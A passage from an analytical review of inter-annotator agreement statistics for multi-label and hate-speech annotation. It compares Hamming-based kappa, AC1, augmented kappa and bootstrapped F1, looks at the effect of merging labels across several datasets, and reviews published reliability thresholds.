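Menzner and Leidner work with Hamming agreement, which has convenient algebra. They record each annotator's answer as a row of zeros and ones, one for each label. Observed agreement is the average Hamming agreement over all pairs of annotators and all items. For each label, they use the same chance agreement as Fleiss' kappa, p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of decisions that tick the label, and they average it over all the labels. For the four sentences,

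coefficient = (0.914 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) = 0.232

This is almost the same as alpha with Hamming distance. Alpha's small-sample correction multiplies expected disagreement by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of sets. With only 12 sets, the correction raises the coefficient from 0.23 to 0.30.

As with kappa for exclusive labels, the overall coefficient is an average of the coefficients for the separate labels, weighted by 2p(1 − p). A label that nobody ticks therefore has zero weight.

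Other chance terms give different weights. AC1's chance term shrinks as ticks become rarer, and it gives each label a weight of p² + (1 − p)², so labels that nobody ticks have the greatest weight. Bennett's S sets chance agreement at 0.5, which gives every label equal weight. The table shows the effect of leaving out the 20 labels, of 31, that the annotators never used.

| Labels counted | Hamming agreement | Pooled-chance coefficient | AC1 | S |
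|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.914 | 0.232 | 0.903 | 0.828 |
| The 11 that somebody ticked | 0.758 | 0.232 | 0.646 | 0.515 |

The pooled-chance coefficient doesn't change, while AC1 falls by more than a quarter. Under AC1, the 20 unused labels had 73% of the total weight, and each counted as perfect agreement. Menzner and Leidner also calculate how low each coefficient could have been if the annotators had ticked each label equally often but agreed as little as possible. The lowest possible value was −0.34 for the pooled-chance coefficient and 0.83 for AC1, so the actual AC1 of 0.90 is much less impressive than it looks.

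They don't conclude that researchers should always drop unused labels. The full list is appropriate if the annotators considered every label, and removing labels after seeing the results can hide that the list was too long. They recommend stating whether the list was fixed in advance and whether annotators had to consider all of it.

The framework is limited because it treats labels as separate questions. If the guidelines say that every "threat" is also "violent", two annotators who disagree about whether a comment is threatening will often disagree on both labels, and Hamming distance counts that one disagreement twice. When labels are linked like this, Menzner and Leidner recommend alpha with a distance designed for the task.

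### Results on simulated labels

Menzner and Leidner also tested the coefficients on simulated data. They drew a true set of labels for each item, with every label present 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. Simulated annotators then either copied the true labels, copied them with a random 10% of decisions reversed, ignored them and ticked labels at the same overall rate, or disagreed as much as the number of ticks allowed. The runs used 3, 5 or 10 annotators, 20, 50 or 100 items, and 5, 10 or 25 labels, with 20 repetitions of each combination.

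The table gives the averages for the first three kinds of annotator. Its last two columns are for methods by other researchers.

| Annotators | Each label present | Pooled-chance coefficient | AC1 | S | Augmented kappa | Bootstrapped F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the truth | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Copy the truth | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 10% errors | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
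| 10% errors | 20% | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Ignore the truth | 50% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ignore the truth | 20% | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When each label was present half the time, the pooled-chance coefficient, AC1 and S gave nearly the same results. When each was present 20% of the time, annotators who ignored the items still had an AC1 of 0.53. Even those who disagreed as much as possible had an AC1 of 0.23, compared with −0.29 for the pooled-chance coefficient. Because AC1 measures agreement against a different baseline, Menzner and Leidner don't treat this as a failure. But anyone who takes an AC1 of 0 to mean "no better than guessing" would badly misread these values.

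The simulation probably understates the gap for harm labels. In each run, all labels were equally common and appeared at least 20% of the time, whereas many kinds of harm appear in a few per cent of items or fewer. Annotators who ticked a label at random 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, would get an AC1 of 0.90. The simulated labels also occurred independently of each other, unlike profanity and insults in real comments.

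### Augmented kappa

Augmented kappa was well below 1 in the simulation even when every annotator gave identical answers. *Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability for multiply labeled data points* (Rosenberg and Binkowski, 2004) introduced the measure for 380 emails that annotators sorted into ten types, such as "question" or "social chat". Annotators could give each email either one label or a primary and a secondary label. Until then, the project had discarded the secondary labels when calculating kappa.

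Rosenberg and Binkowski divide one vote between an annotator's two labels. The primary label gets a weight between 0.5 and 1, and the secondary label gets the rest. To find two annotators' agreement on an email, they multiply the annotators' weights for each label and add up the products. They calculate chance agreement from the average weight each annotator gave to each label.

Suppose Ana and Ben both tick "hate" and "threat" for a comment, and each label gets a weight of 0.5. Their agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, although their answers are identical. If Ben had ticked only "hate", their agreement would still have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so this measure gives a full match on two labels the same score as a partial one. Identical sets with more labels score even lower, at only 0.2 for five equally weighted labels. In the simulation, annotators who agreed perfectly had an augmented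 kappa of 0.38 when each label was present 20% of the time and 0.04 when it was present 80% of the time.

Dividing an annotator's vote between two labels makes sense if an item has one true label and the annotator is unsure which it is, but not if a comment is both hateful and threatening. Rosenberg and Binkowski knew that some emails contained both a question and an answer, and they used the measure mainly to find problems in the labelling guidelines. Average kappa was 0.299 when they ignored secondary labels and 0.281 when they weighted both labels equally. Looking at individual emails was more useful. For 47 of the 380, agreement improved with equal weights, usually because annotators had chosen the same two labels but disagreed about which was primary.

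### Estimating chance by simulation

Allowing several labels also makes accidental overlap more likely. If two annotators each pick one of ten labels at random, they match 10% of the time. If each picks two, they share at least one label 38% of the time, and if each picks three, 71% of the time. A study that counts any shared label as agreement will therefore tend to report higher agreement when annotators choose more labels.

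Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-label Annotations*, propose estimating this effect by bootstrapping, which uses repeated random draws to calculate how much agreement chance alone would produce. The method works with any measure, including those with no simple formula for chance agreement. They applied it to agreement on shared labels, augmented kappa, precision, recall and F1. For a single pair of label sets, F1 is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of labels in the two sets, so {hate, threat} and {hate} score 0.67. Marchal and colleagues found that the share of items with two labels affected the uncorrected measures, and that the correction can make datasets easier to compare.

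In the simulation, bootstrapped F1 was 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for random ticking and within 0.04 of the pooled-chance coefficient when annotators made 10% errors. That closeness is reassuring because F1 ignores shared blanks, whereas the Hamming agreement behind the pooled-chance coefficient counts them. The two figures were further apart on the four news sentences, at 0.37 and 0.23. Menzner and Leidner object that a simulated chance term is harder to interpret than a formula, and that ignoring shared blanks discards evidence that annotators agreed a label didn't apply. The second objection is strong when annotators check the labels carefully, but weak when they skim a long list.

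### Reporting each label separately

Like the overall kappa for exclusive labels, all these methods can hide large differences between labels. In the news example, the overall coefficient was 0.23, but the coefficients for single labels ranged from −0.13 for "political bias" to 1.00 for "faulty analogy". All the annotators had given "faulty analogy" only to the first sentence. Without that label, the overall coefficient would have been 0.14.

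*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* reports Fleiss' kappa for each label on 158 song segments that four annotators labelled independently. Kappa was 0.65 for whether a segment was toxic at all. Among the types of toxicity, it was 0.84 for profanity, 0.75 for drug references, 0.67 for misogyny, 0.64 for violence, 0.57 for "other" and 0.50 for gang references. It was −0.0016 for casteism, meaning insults or discrimination based on caste. Kappa was undefined for harmful religious content because the annotators' answers never varied.

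The researchers attribute the result for casteism mainly to its rarity, and add that annotators may need context to tell discrimination from a reference to cultural identity. Four annotators made 632 decisions about casteism, and a kappa of −0.0016 results if exactly one of those decisions was a tick. Apparently, one annotator saw casteism in one segment and the other three didn't. This single disagreement provides almost no evidence about whether the annotators could recognise casteism in general.

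That one tick would still have a large effect on a simple average, since the mean kappa is 0.57 for the seven types that have a value and 0.66 without casteism. Weighting the average by 2p(1 − p) would remove almost all of casteism's influence, but readers wouldn't learn that the study had failed to test it. Publishing the number of ticks beside each kappa avoids both problems. The counts matter here because 2,238 of the dataset's 2,396 segments had only one annotator, so anyone studying casteism has to rely on labels of unknown reliability.

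The kappas for the different types aren't independent evidence either. Annotators had to choose at least one type for every toxic segment and none for the others, so if only one of two annotators considered a segment toxic, they automatically disagreed about at least one type too. A researcher could separate the two kinds of disagreement by also calculating agreement on types for only the segments both annotators considered toxic.

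### Different answers that are both correct

Every measure so far counts a difference between two label sets as disagreement, although the annotators might not. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) investigated this in *ToxiREX*, using Reddit comments in six languages. Annotators described the main toxic implication of each comment they considered toxic, then answered questions about that implication, such as who the target was and whether the comment attacked the target's behaviour or nature.

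Agreement looked poor. Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the six languages, was 0.42 for whether a comment might be toxic. Among comments in which all three annotators saw a toxic implication, kappa was 0.36 for the target, 0.24 for the kind of claim and 0.03 for whether the comment used a stereotype.

Schouten and colleagues then had the annotators of the English comments review their disagreements on 47 comments. The annotators corrected their own mistakes and sorted the remaining differences by cause. They called a difference "orthogonal" if they accepted the other answers as equally correct. For example, one comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was divine punishment and accused President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, another that Erdoğan had behaved badly, and the third that his government had. They later agreed that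 all three answers were right.

Before this review, all the annotators gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences were "subjective", meaning the annotators preferred their own reading but considered the others valid.

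The effect was larger when Schouten and colleagues compared whole interpretations. The annotators gave identical answers to every question for only 4% of the comments, and long label lists reduce exact agreement in the same way. Correcting errors and accounting for orthogonal answers raised the figure to 43%.

Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which made annotators choose one main implication. Two people who noticed the same two implications could therefore give different answers. Letting them record both would probably have turned some orthogonal differences into partial or full matches. Other differences would remain, because people asked to tick "all that apply" often stop early, as when one car-advert annotator picked fewer features than the other.

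The review also made agreement easier to reach, because the annotators could see each other's answers and only had to accept them as reasonable, not arrive at them independently. The selection of comments also favoured agreement, since the annotators had already agreed on the first four questions for all 47, including whether each comment was potentially toxic. The results are therefore good evidence that annotators can describe the same harm in different but compatible ways, but they don't apply to cases where one annotator sees harm and another sees none.

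No distance between label sets can show whether two annotators' different answers are compatible. If one chooses {insult} and the other {threat}, the Jaccard overlap is 0 whether the comment contains both or only one. To check compatibility, a researcher can wait until the annotators have finished working independently, then show them each other's labels for a sample of items and ask which ones they would accept. The researcher should report the share they accept alongside the original coefficient, because it measures whether the labels are defensible rather than whether another annotator would reproduce them.

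## Studies that compare simple and detailed labelling schemes

The Yahoo annotators' kappa fell from 0.843 for a yes/no question to 0.456 for subtypes of abuse, but the two figures may also come from different comments. A cleaner comparison is to calculate agreement twice on the same annotations, before and after merging some of the labels. Another is to have different annotators label the same items using different schemes.

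### Scoring the same annotations twice

Del Vigna and colleagues (2017), in *Hate Me, Hate Me Not*, had five students label 1,687 Italian comments as no hate, weak hate or strong hate. Kappa was 0.19, and merging weak and strong hate raised it to 0.26. Because kappa rose, the merging rule implies that the students confused weak and strong hate more, relative to chance, than they confused labels overall. But 0.26 is still very low, so they also disagreed a great deal about whether a comment was hateful at all.

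Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024), in *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, report three-class and two-class agreement for seven datasets, called REACT. They asked data collectors for positive, neutral and hateful sentences about a particular group, such as Korean sentences about women. Another native speaker then labelled some of the sentences. The two-class figures merge "positive" and "neutral" into "non-hateful".

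| Language and target group | Sentences | Kappa, three classes | Kappa, two classes | Alpha, three classes | Alpha, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans, Black people | 92 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Afrikaans, LGBTQ people | 352 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Ukrainian, Russians | 987 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Ukrainian, Russian speakers | 1,200 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
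| Russian, LGBTQ people | 115 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Russian, war victims | 193 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Korean, women | 120 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Merging classes raised kappa in six of the seven datasets, with the largest rise for the 1,200 Ukrainian sentences about Russian speakers. The collectors supplied 400 sentences for each of the three classes, so chance agreement is exactly 1/3, and the kappa of 0.47 before merging means that the two labels differed on about 35% of sentences. Merging "positive" and "neutral" reduced this to about 6%, so more than four-fifths of the disagreements were between those two classes, a distinction that matters little for a hate-speech filter.

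In the Korean dataset, kappa fell because most disagreements were about whether a sentence was hateful. If the 120 sentences were evenly divided among the three classes, the labels differed on about 27 sentences before merging and 21 after. The fall is weak evidence, though, since three fewer disagreements about whether a sentence was hateful would have prevented it.

Merging "positive" and "neutral" lowered alpha in three datasets, including the Afrikaans one about LGBTQ people, where kappa barely changed. With three classes, alpha is well above kappa in most rows, probably because Ye and colleagues treated the classes as an ordered scale and gave partial credit for near misses, although they don't say which distances they used. If so, alpha already discounted much of the confusion between "positive" and "neutral", so merging them removed less measured disagreement.

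Most of these kappas are much higher than Del Vigna and colleagues' 0.26, but the material was easier to label than ordinary comments. The collectors looked for sentences that fit a category, and they sometimes wrote their own, used ChatGPT or edited a sentence to make its attitude clearer.

Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, studied 20,000 tweets from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Twenty-six trained annotators worked in pairs and chose one of five categories for each tweet. The pairs agreed on 78% of tweets on average, with a kappa of 0.54.

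| Category | Share of final labels | Kappa against all other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67.6% | 0.64 |
| Hostility | 19.5% | 0.53 |
| Criticism | 7.2% | 0.27 |
| Discussion of prejudice | 5.1% | 0.46 |
| Counter speech | 0.6% | 0.33 |

Merging counter speech, which challenges abuse, with discussion of prejudice mainly replaced two rare, unreliable labels with a somewhat more reliable one, which had a kappa of 0.5. Vidgen and colleagues say the merger markedly improved overall agreement, but counter speech is too rare to have had that effect. If annotators used it about as often as it appears in the final labels, merging would have raised the overall kappa by less than 0.03, even if every time one annotator chose counter speech, another had chosen discussion of prejudice.

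Merging the four categories other than "neutral" into one gives a kappa of 0.64, the same as the kappa for "neutral" in the five-label scheme. Reducing five labels to a yes/no distinction therefore raised kappa only modestly, from 0.54 to 0.64, and lost the distinctions among the four merged categories.

### Where the disagreements fall

The gain was modest because most disagreements were about whether a tweet was "neutral". The two annotators disagreed on 4,478 tweets, which experts then settled, and 34% of the annotators' original labels for these tweets were "neutral". Two annotators who disagree can't both have chosen "neutral", so one of them chose it for about 68% of these tweets. Merging the other four categories would remove only the remaining 32% of disagreements and raise percent agreement from 78% to about 85%.

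Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, similarly analysed HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

The paper emphasises the 42.6% of disputed posts where annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Merging those two labels would make these posts unanimous, but the other 545 disputed posts had at least one vote for "normal" and would stay disputed. Across the 1,924 test posts in the paper's breakdown, merging would raise unanimous agreement from 51% to 72%.

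Kappa would rise too. If workers used the three labels in the same proportions as the majority decisions, only about 27% of chance disagreements would be between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with 43% of actual disagreements. If every disputed post split two to one, kappa would rise from about 0.50 to about 0.61. This is a rough estimate, but the change is similar to the one in the East Asian prejudice corpus.

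Muhumuza and colleagues also found that workers disagreed on 67.9% of posts that the majority labelled "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hateful" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal". "Offensive" lies between the other two labels and can be confused with either, so it would attract more disputes even if it were defined as clearly as they are.

A three-way kappa can also give very little information about agreement on the boundary that matters most. Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators give each tweet one of three labels, and the overall kappa was 0.50. In a follow-up, two annotators sorted the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent. The table compares the study's worldwide English sample with its four country samples of 45,000 tweets each.

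| Sample | Three-way kappa | Hateful tweets in the follow-up | Kappa, violent or non-violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, worldwide | 0.422 | 114 | 0.659 |
| United States | 0.641 | 137 | 0.386 |
| India | 0.627 | 294 | 0.608 |
| Nigeria | 0.525 | 107 | 0.481 |
| Kenya | 0.505 | 117 | 0.487 |

At most 0.7% of the tweets in any sample went on to the follow-up, and offensive tweets were far more common than hateful ones. "Hate" therefore has very little effect on the three-way kappa, which mostly measures agreement about what is offensive. Tonneau and colleagues write that people only moderately agree about the boundary between hate and non-hate, but an overall kappa of 0.50 is weak evidence for this. A kappa for "hate" against the other two labels would test it directly.

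The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Each sample had its own tweets and three annotators, so the higher three-way kappa in the United States than in Kenya could reflect clearer tweets, a different mix of labels or three people who happened to think alike. Kappa was higher for the follow-up than for the three-way question in seven of the eight language samples, but lower in all four country samples.

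Annotators labelling prompts to AI systems also disagreed after their labels were merged. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six students relabelled difficult prompts from an existing safety dataset as "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". When these labels were reduced to safe and harmful, kappa was 0.55, based on 225 prompts and 945 pairs of annotators. The paper gives no kappa for the four-point scale, so readers can't tell whether merging improved agreement.

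Ferrao and colleagues justify the reduction by noting that most disagreements were between adjacent labels rather than across the boundary between safe and harmful. However, the adjacent labels "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are on opposite sides of that boundary. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that about 22.5% of pairs disagreed about whether the prompt was harmful.

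The researchers selected prompts that were hard for a set of classifiers to judge, which would lower this agreement figure. They also let annotators flag prompts for removal, including ones too ambiguous to label, and removed 11.4% of the annotations, which would raise it.

### Giving annotators different schemes

In all these studies, the annotators used the detailed labels and the researchers merged them afterwards. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, instead tested whether annotators agree more when they never have to decide directly whether something is hate speech. They divided 24 people, mostly academics and students, into two groups of 12 and gave both groups the same 15 comments from Maltese news sites.

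One group read the definition of hate speech in Maltese criminal law and answered yes or no to whether each comment was hate speech. The other group recorded whether a comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whom it targeted, and how it expressed the attitude, for example through an insult, a stereotype, a suggestion or a threat. The researchers then converted the detailed answers to yes or no, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority group or one of its members, and contained a suggestion or a threat.

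| | Direct yes/no question | Detailed scheme reduced to yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa, as published | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa, as published | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The two rows of kappas are almost certainly swapped. Randolph's kappa is another name for Bennett's S, which for a yes/no question is twice the percent agreement, minus 1. That gives 0.54 and 0.69, the values in the row for Fleiss' kappa. The real Fleiss' kappas are therefore probably 0.48 and 0.58, so the detailed scheme still did better, but by 0.10 rather than 0.15.

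Fifteen comments are too few to establish a difference of this size with confidence. When 12 annotators split evenly on a comment, 45% of pairs agree. If two such comments became unanimous, average agreement would rise by about 7 percentage points, nearly the whole difference between the groups. The groups were balanced for age and gender but contained different people, so the difference could also reflect who was in each group.

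The detailed scheme may also have done better because it defined hate speech more narrowly. If the kappas are in their probable order and "yes" was the less common answer in both groups, about 34% of answers were "yes" under the direct question and about 24% under the detailed scheme. Three of the 15 comments incited violence, and another three were discriminatory without inciting anything. Some annotators answering the direct question may have counted the discriminatory comments as hate speech, whereas the researchers' rule would exclude them unless an annotator had recorded a suggestion or a threat. A direct question with an equally narrow definition might have done just as well.

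Annotators using the detailed scheme agreed much less about how a comment expressed its attitude than about the attitude itself and its target. Reducing the answers to yes or no discarded most of that disagreement. The result therefore supports asking several concrete questions to reach one decision, but it doesn't show that all the detailed labels were reliable.

Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, compared three schemes in a much larger study. At least three crowd workers labelled each of 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma under each scheme. The first was a yes/no question about hate speech. The second was a five-point scale from +1 (positive) to −3 (open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination). In the third, called best-worst scaling, workers saw four tweets at a time and picked the most and the least hateful.

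According to the crowdsourcing platform's confidence scores, workers agreed completely on about 70% of tweets with the yes/no question, 25% with the five-point scale and 40% with best-worst scaling. Poletto and colleagues warn that these figures aren't directly comparable. If three people chose at random, with each option equally likely, they would all agree 25% of the time on a yes/no question but only 4% of the time on a five-point scale. A worker who chose −2 when two others chose −1 also counted as disagreeing, although all three considered the tweet negative.

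Much of the 70% unanimity could be due to chance. If every tweet had three equally trusted workers, 70% unanimity means that average pairwise agreement was 80%. A majority called 16% of tweets hateful, so between 15% and 26% of individual answers were "yes". That puts kappa between 0.23 and 0.48. The paper doesn't give enough detail for a similar estimate on the five-point scale, so it is unclear which scheme was more reliable after correcting for chance.

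Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the labels "hateful" and "offensive" with a graduated harm scale, and predict that annotators would disagree less at the boundary. A scale could turn a full disagreement into a smaller one, but annotators would still have to decide where to place each comment. The five-point scale described above didn't produce identical answers more often than the yes/no question, and it took workers about twice as long.

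### Confirming a category that is already attached

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) presents 8,270 harmful Arabic prompts sorted into 12 classes, made up of 11 named hazards, such as privacy violations and violent crimes, and a category called "Others". It seems to be an exception to the pattern of reliability falling as labels multiply, because its kappa of 0.888 is higher than most of the kappas for simple yes/no distinctions in other studies.

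The people who checked the categories had an easier task than choosing among 12 labels, because two AI models had already labelled each prompt. One person settled cases where the models disagreed, and another removed prompts that weren't really harmful. A third then decided whether each remaining prompt fitted its category. Prompts that didn't fit went to "Others".

If the 0.888 compares people who worked this way, it could be high even if they could not spot wrong categories at all. Suppose the 11 hazards are equally common and two validators each reject a random 5.4% of the attached categories. They both accept the category for 89.5% of prompts and both reject it for 0.3%, so their final labels match on 89.8%. Chance agreement on 12 classes is only about 0.08, so kappa is 0.888. But their decisions to accept or reject are unrelated, so the kappa for those decisions is 0.

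Real validators would do better than this, and most of the attached categories may well have been right. The calculation only shows that a kappa on the final classes counts agreement that was already present when the validators started as if they had produced it. People may also accept a plausible suggestion that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. If a prompt asks for help spreading a stolen intimate photo, "privacy" and "sex-related crimes" could both seem acceptable.

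Two better measures would be kappa for the decisions to accept or reject, and the agreement between people who categorise a sample of prompts without seeing any suggestion. Having people confirm suggested labels is a sensible, cheap way to clean a large dataset, but it can't show that 12 categories are easy to tell apart.

### Telling the causes apart

The studies suggest at least six reasons why agreement falls when a scheme becomes more detailed. A single kappa value can't show which reasons apply, but each produces a different pattern in the labels, and a suitable comparison could isolate it.

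| Cause | Pattern in the labels | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred boundary | Annotators confuse the same two labels in both directions | Rewrite only the definitions of those two labels, then have new annotators label the same items |
| Different severity thresholds | Some annotators consistently choose the harsher label | Give annotators many of the same items and compare how often each uses the harsher label |
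| Rare labels | Kappa is low and varies widely between pairs of annotators | Have the same annotators label a sample with more examples of the rare label |
| Inherited disagreement | Only one annotator reaches a follow-up question | Score the follow-up on all items, then only on those where both annotators reached it |
| Forced single choice | Annotators choose different labels but would accept each other's | Let a random half of the annotators choose several labels |
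| Guideline load | Annotators misapply rules, even on easy items | Ask the same question with short and with long guidelines |

The line between hostility and criticism in the East Asian prejudice corpus was blurred, depending partly on whether a tweet attacked a state or a people and partly on its wording. According to Vidgen and colleagues, accusing the Chinese Communist Party of hiding information is criticism, but adding that this is just like them makes it hostility. In 347 of the disputed cases, the experts chose a category that neither annotator had picked. Most often, one annotator had chosen "hostility" and the other "neutral", and the experts settled on "criticism".

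When some workers apply a definition more strictly than others, their disagreement can easily be mistaken for an unclear boundary between labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that HateXplain's workers had highlighted to explain their labels. When one worker chose "hateful" and another "offensive" for the same post, 58% of such pairs shared at least half of all the words that either worker had highlighted. The workers usually reacted to the same words, so careless reading is a less likely explanation, but they may still have understood the definitions differently rather than differed in strictness. In HateXplain, 106 workers each labelled at least 50 training posts, so a researcher could check whether some were consistently stricter than others.

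Rarity can lower kappa without any increase in the number of labels. Tonneau and colleagues also asked annotators yes/no questions about whether tweets were scams and whether they contained adult content. Raw agreement was above 97% on both questions, but the average kappa across the eight languages was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. The researchers attribute the lower figure to scams being rare and harder to recognise. Separating these two explanations would require a sample with more scams.

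The East Asian prejudice corpus also shows how disagreement on one question affects agreement on follow-up questions. Annotators who called a tweet hostile then recorded whether it was threatening. Of the 3,898 tweets with a final label of "hostility", only 2,339 had two annotators who reached this question. Both saw a threat in 99 of these tweets and only one did in 251, so positive agreement was 44%. On another 107 tweets, one annotator saw a threat but the other hadn't considered the tweet hostile. Counting the missing answers as "no" lowers positive agreement to 36%.

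Some follow-up labels were wrong because of an earlier mistake rather than a difference of opinion, and a scheme with more steps has more places where such mistakes can start. Vidgen and colleagues examined 340 tweets that their classifier appeared to have mislabelled and found that the human label was wrong for 58 of them. In 22 cases, the annotator had given detailed labels to a tweet that wasn't relevant to East Asia, often because they relied too heavily on its hashtags.

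Forcing annotators to choose one category adds disagreement when a tweet fits several, so the guidelines ranked the categories. For example, a tweet that defended Chinese scientists but called their government liars contained both counter speech and hostility, and annotators had to label it "hostility". The ranking makes labels more consistent if everyone remembers it and notices both elements, but it also hides the counter speech from anyone using the data. Letting annotators tick both categories would preserve it, but two annotators' labels could then match only partly.

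The evidence on guideline load is the weakest. The Maltese annotators blamed their inexperience for their low agreement on how comments expressed an attitude, but those labels were also subjective and numerous. At Yahoo, the crowd workers had shorter guidelines than the trained annotators, but also less training. None of these studies varied guideline length while keeping the question and the annotators' training the same.

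### Why merging differs from asking a simpler question

When a researcher merges "hate" and "offensive", the merged label records whether a comment is hateful or offensive, which is a different question from whether it is hateful. In the ketchup example, Ana and Ben both chose "offensive" from three labels, so they still agree after merging. If they had been asked only whether the comment was hateful, Ben might have said yes because he disliked the insult and had no milder label for it, and he would then have disagreed with Ana.

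The number of comments that count as harmful also depends on the options annotators are given. In Poletto and colleagues' study, when annotators were asked directly whether each tweet was hateful, a majority said yes for 16% of tweets. On the five-point scale, about 73% of the same tweets had a negative average rating, most of them only mildly negative. With a cut-off of −0.5, 25% of tweets counted as hateful, and with a cut-off of −1, 10% did. A different cut-off could bring the share closer to 16%, but it might not select the same tweets as the direct question.

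Merging mutually exclusive labels can never lower percent agreement, but asking annotators a simpler question can. The simpler question may spare them a difficult distinction, or it may let them decide by instinct what a detailed scheme would make them check, such as whether the target is a protected group. The Maltese pilot suggests that these checks can help, but it needs repeating with hundreds of comments and with annotators randomly assigned to the schemes. One group should answer the direct question and another should follow the detailed scheme, both using the same definition of hate speech. A third group could answer the direct question after reading the detailed guidelines, which would show whether any benefit came from the extra questions or just from the clearer instructions.

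## What level of agreement is acceptable for judgements of harm

A kappa of 0.50 for hate-speech labels is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often compare it with published cut-offs. The two best-known sets come from medical statistics and from content analysis, a social-science method for coding material such as newspaper articles. The two sets contradict each other, and later users mostly left out the warnings that came with them.

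### Where the cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called a kappa of up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans. The published counts give kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, which are both "fair" on this scale even though the neurologists disagreed on more than half of the patients in each city.

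The stricter standard comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha. In content analysis, values above 0.80 count as good, and values between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. One reason Krippendorff gave is that researchers often can't find an association between two variables if the labels for both have a reliability below 0.7. Spearman's formula from 1904 explains the difficulty:

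observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of variable 1 × reliability of variable 2)

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hateful posts also tend to be sarcastic, and the true correlation is 0.40. If annotators label both qualities with a reliability of 0.7, the correlation in the data will be about 0.28. With a reliability of 0.3, it will be about 0.12. That is a serious loss, but the correlation doesn't drop suddenly when reliability falls below 0.7, and a sample of 1,000 posts is large enough to detect even a correlation of 0.12.

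Kappa became standard in language research after Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) criticised the measures that dialogue researchers were using. One of them compared each annotator with the majority, which guarantees at least 50% agreement on a yes/no question even if everyone guesses. Carletta recommended kappa and repeated Krippendorff's two thresholds, but cautioned that the right level depends entirely on what the labels are for. The paper left open whether language researchers could reach such levels.

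According to Artstein and Poesio, researchers have long aimed for a reliability of 0.80, or failing that 0.67. Krippendorff became stricter and by 2004 considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". In Artstein and Poesio's own projects, only values above 0.80 ensured labels of reasonable quality. Even so, they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose, because other researchers have built useful collections with a reliability of about 0.7.

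Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise against using Landis and Koch's bands. They are right that the bands have no theoretical basis, but wrong that they assume a yes/no question, since the neurologists in Landis and Koch's example chose from four classes. An alpha of 0.64 is "substantial" by Landis and Koch's standard but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's.

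Agreeing on one scale wouldn't solve the problem, because the accuracy needed to reach the same cut-off depends heavily on how common offensive comments are. In the earlier model of random errors, annotators can each mislabel 5.3% of comments and still reach a kappa of 0.80 when half the comments are offensive. When 1% are offensive, they can each mislabel only 0.25%.

Whether agreement is acceptable also depends on the label set. Ana and Ben's three-way labels had a kappa of 0.66, just below Krippendorff's lower limit, and merging "hate" and "offensive" raised it to 0.79.

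### What annotators of harmful content achieve

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues asked 56 internet users to each judge the same 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. A randomly chosen 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, about as low as the kappa of 0.19 for Del Vigna's Italian comments. Showing the definition didn't consistently raise alpha.

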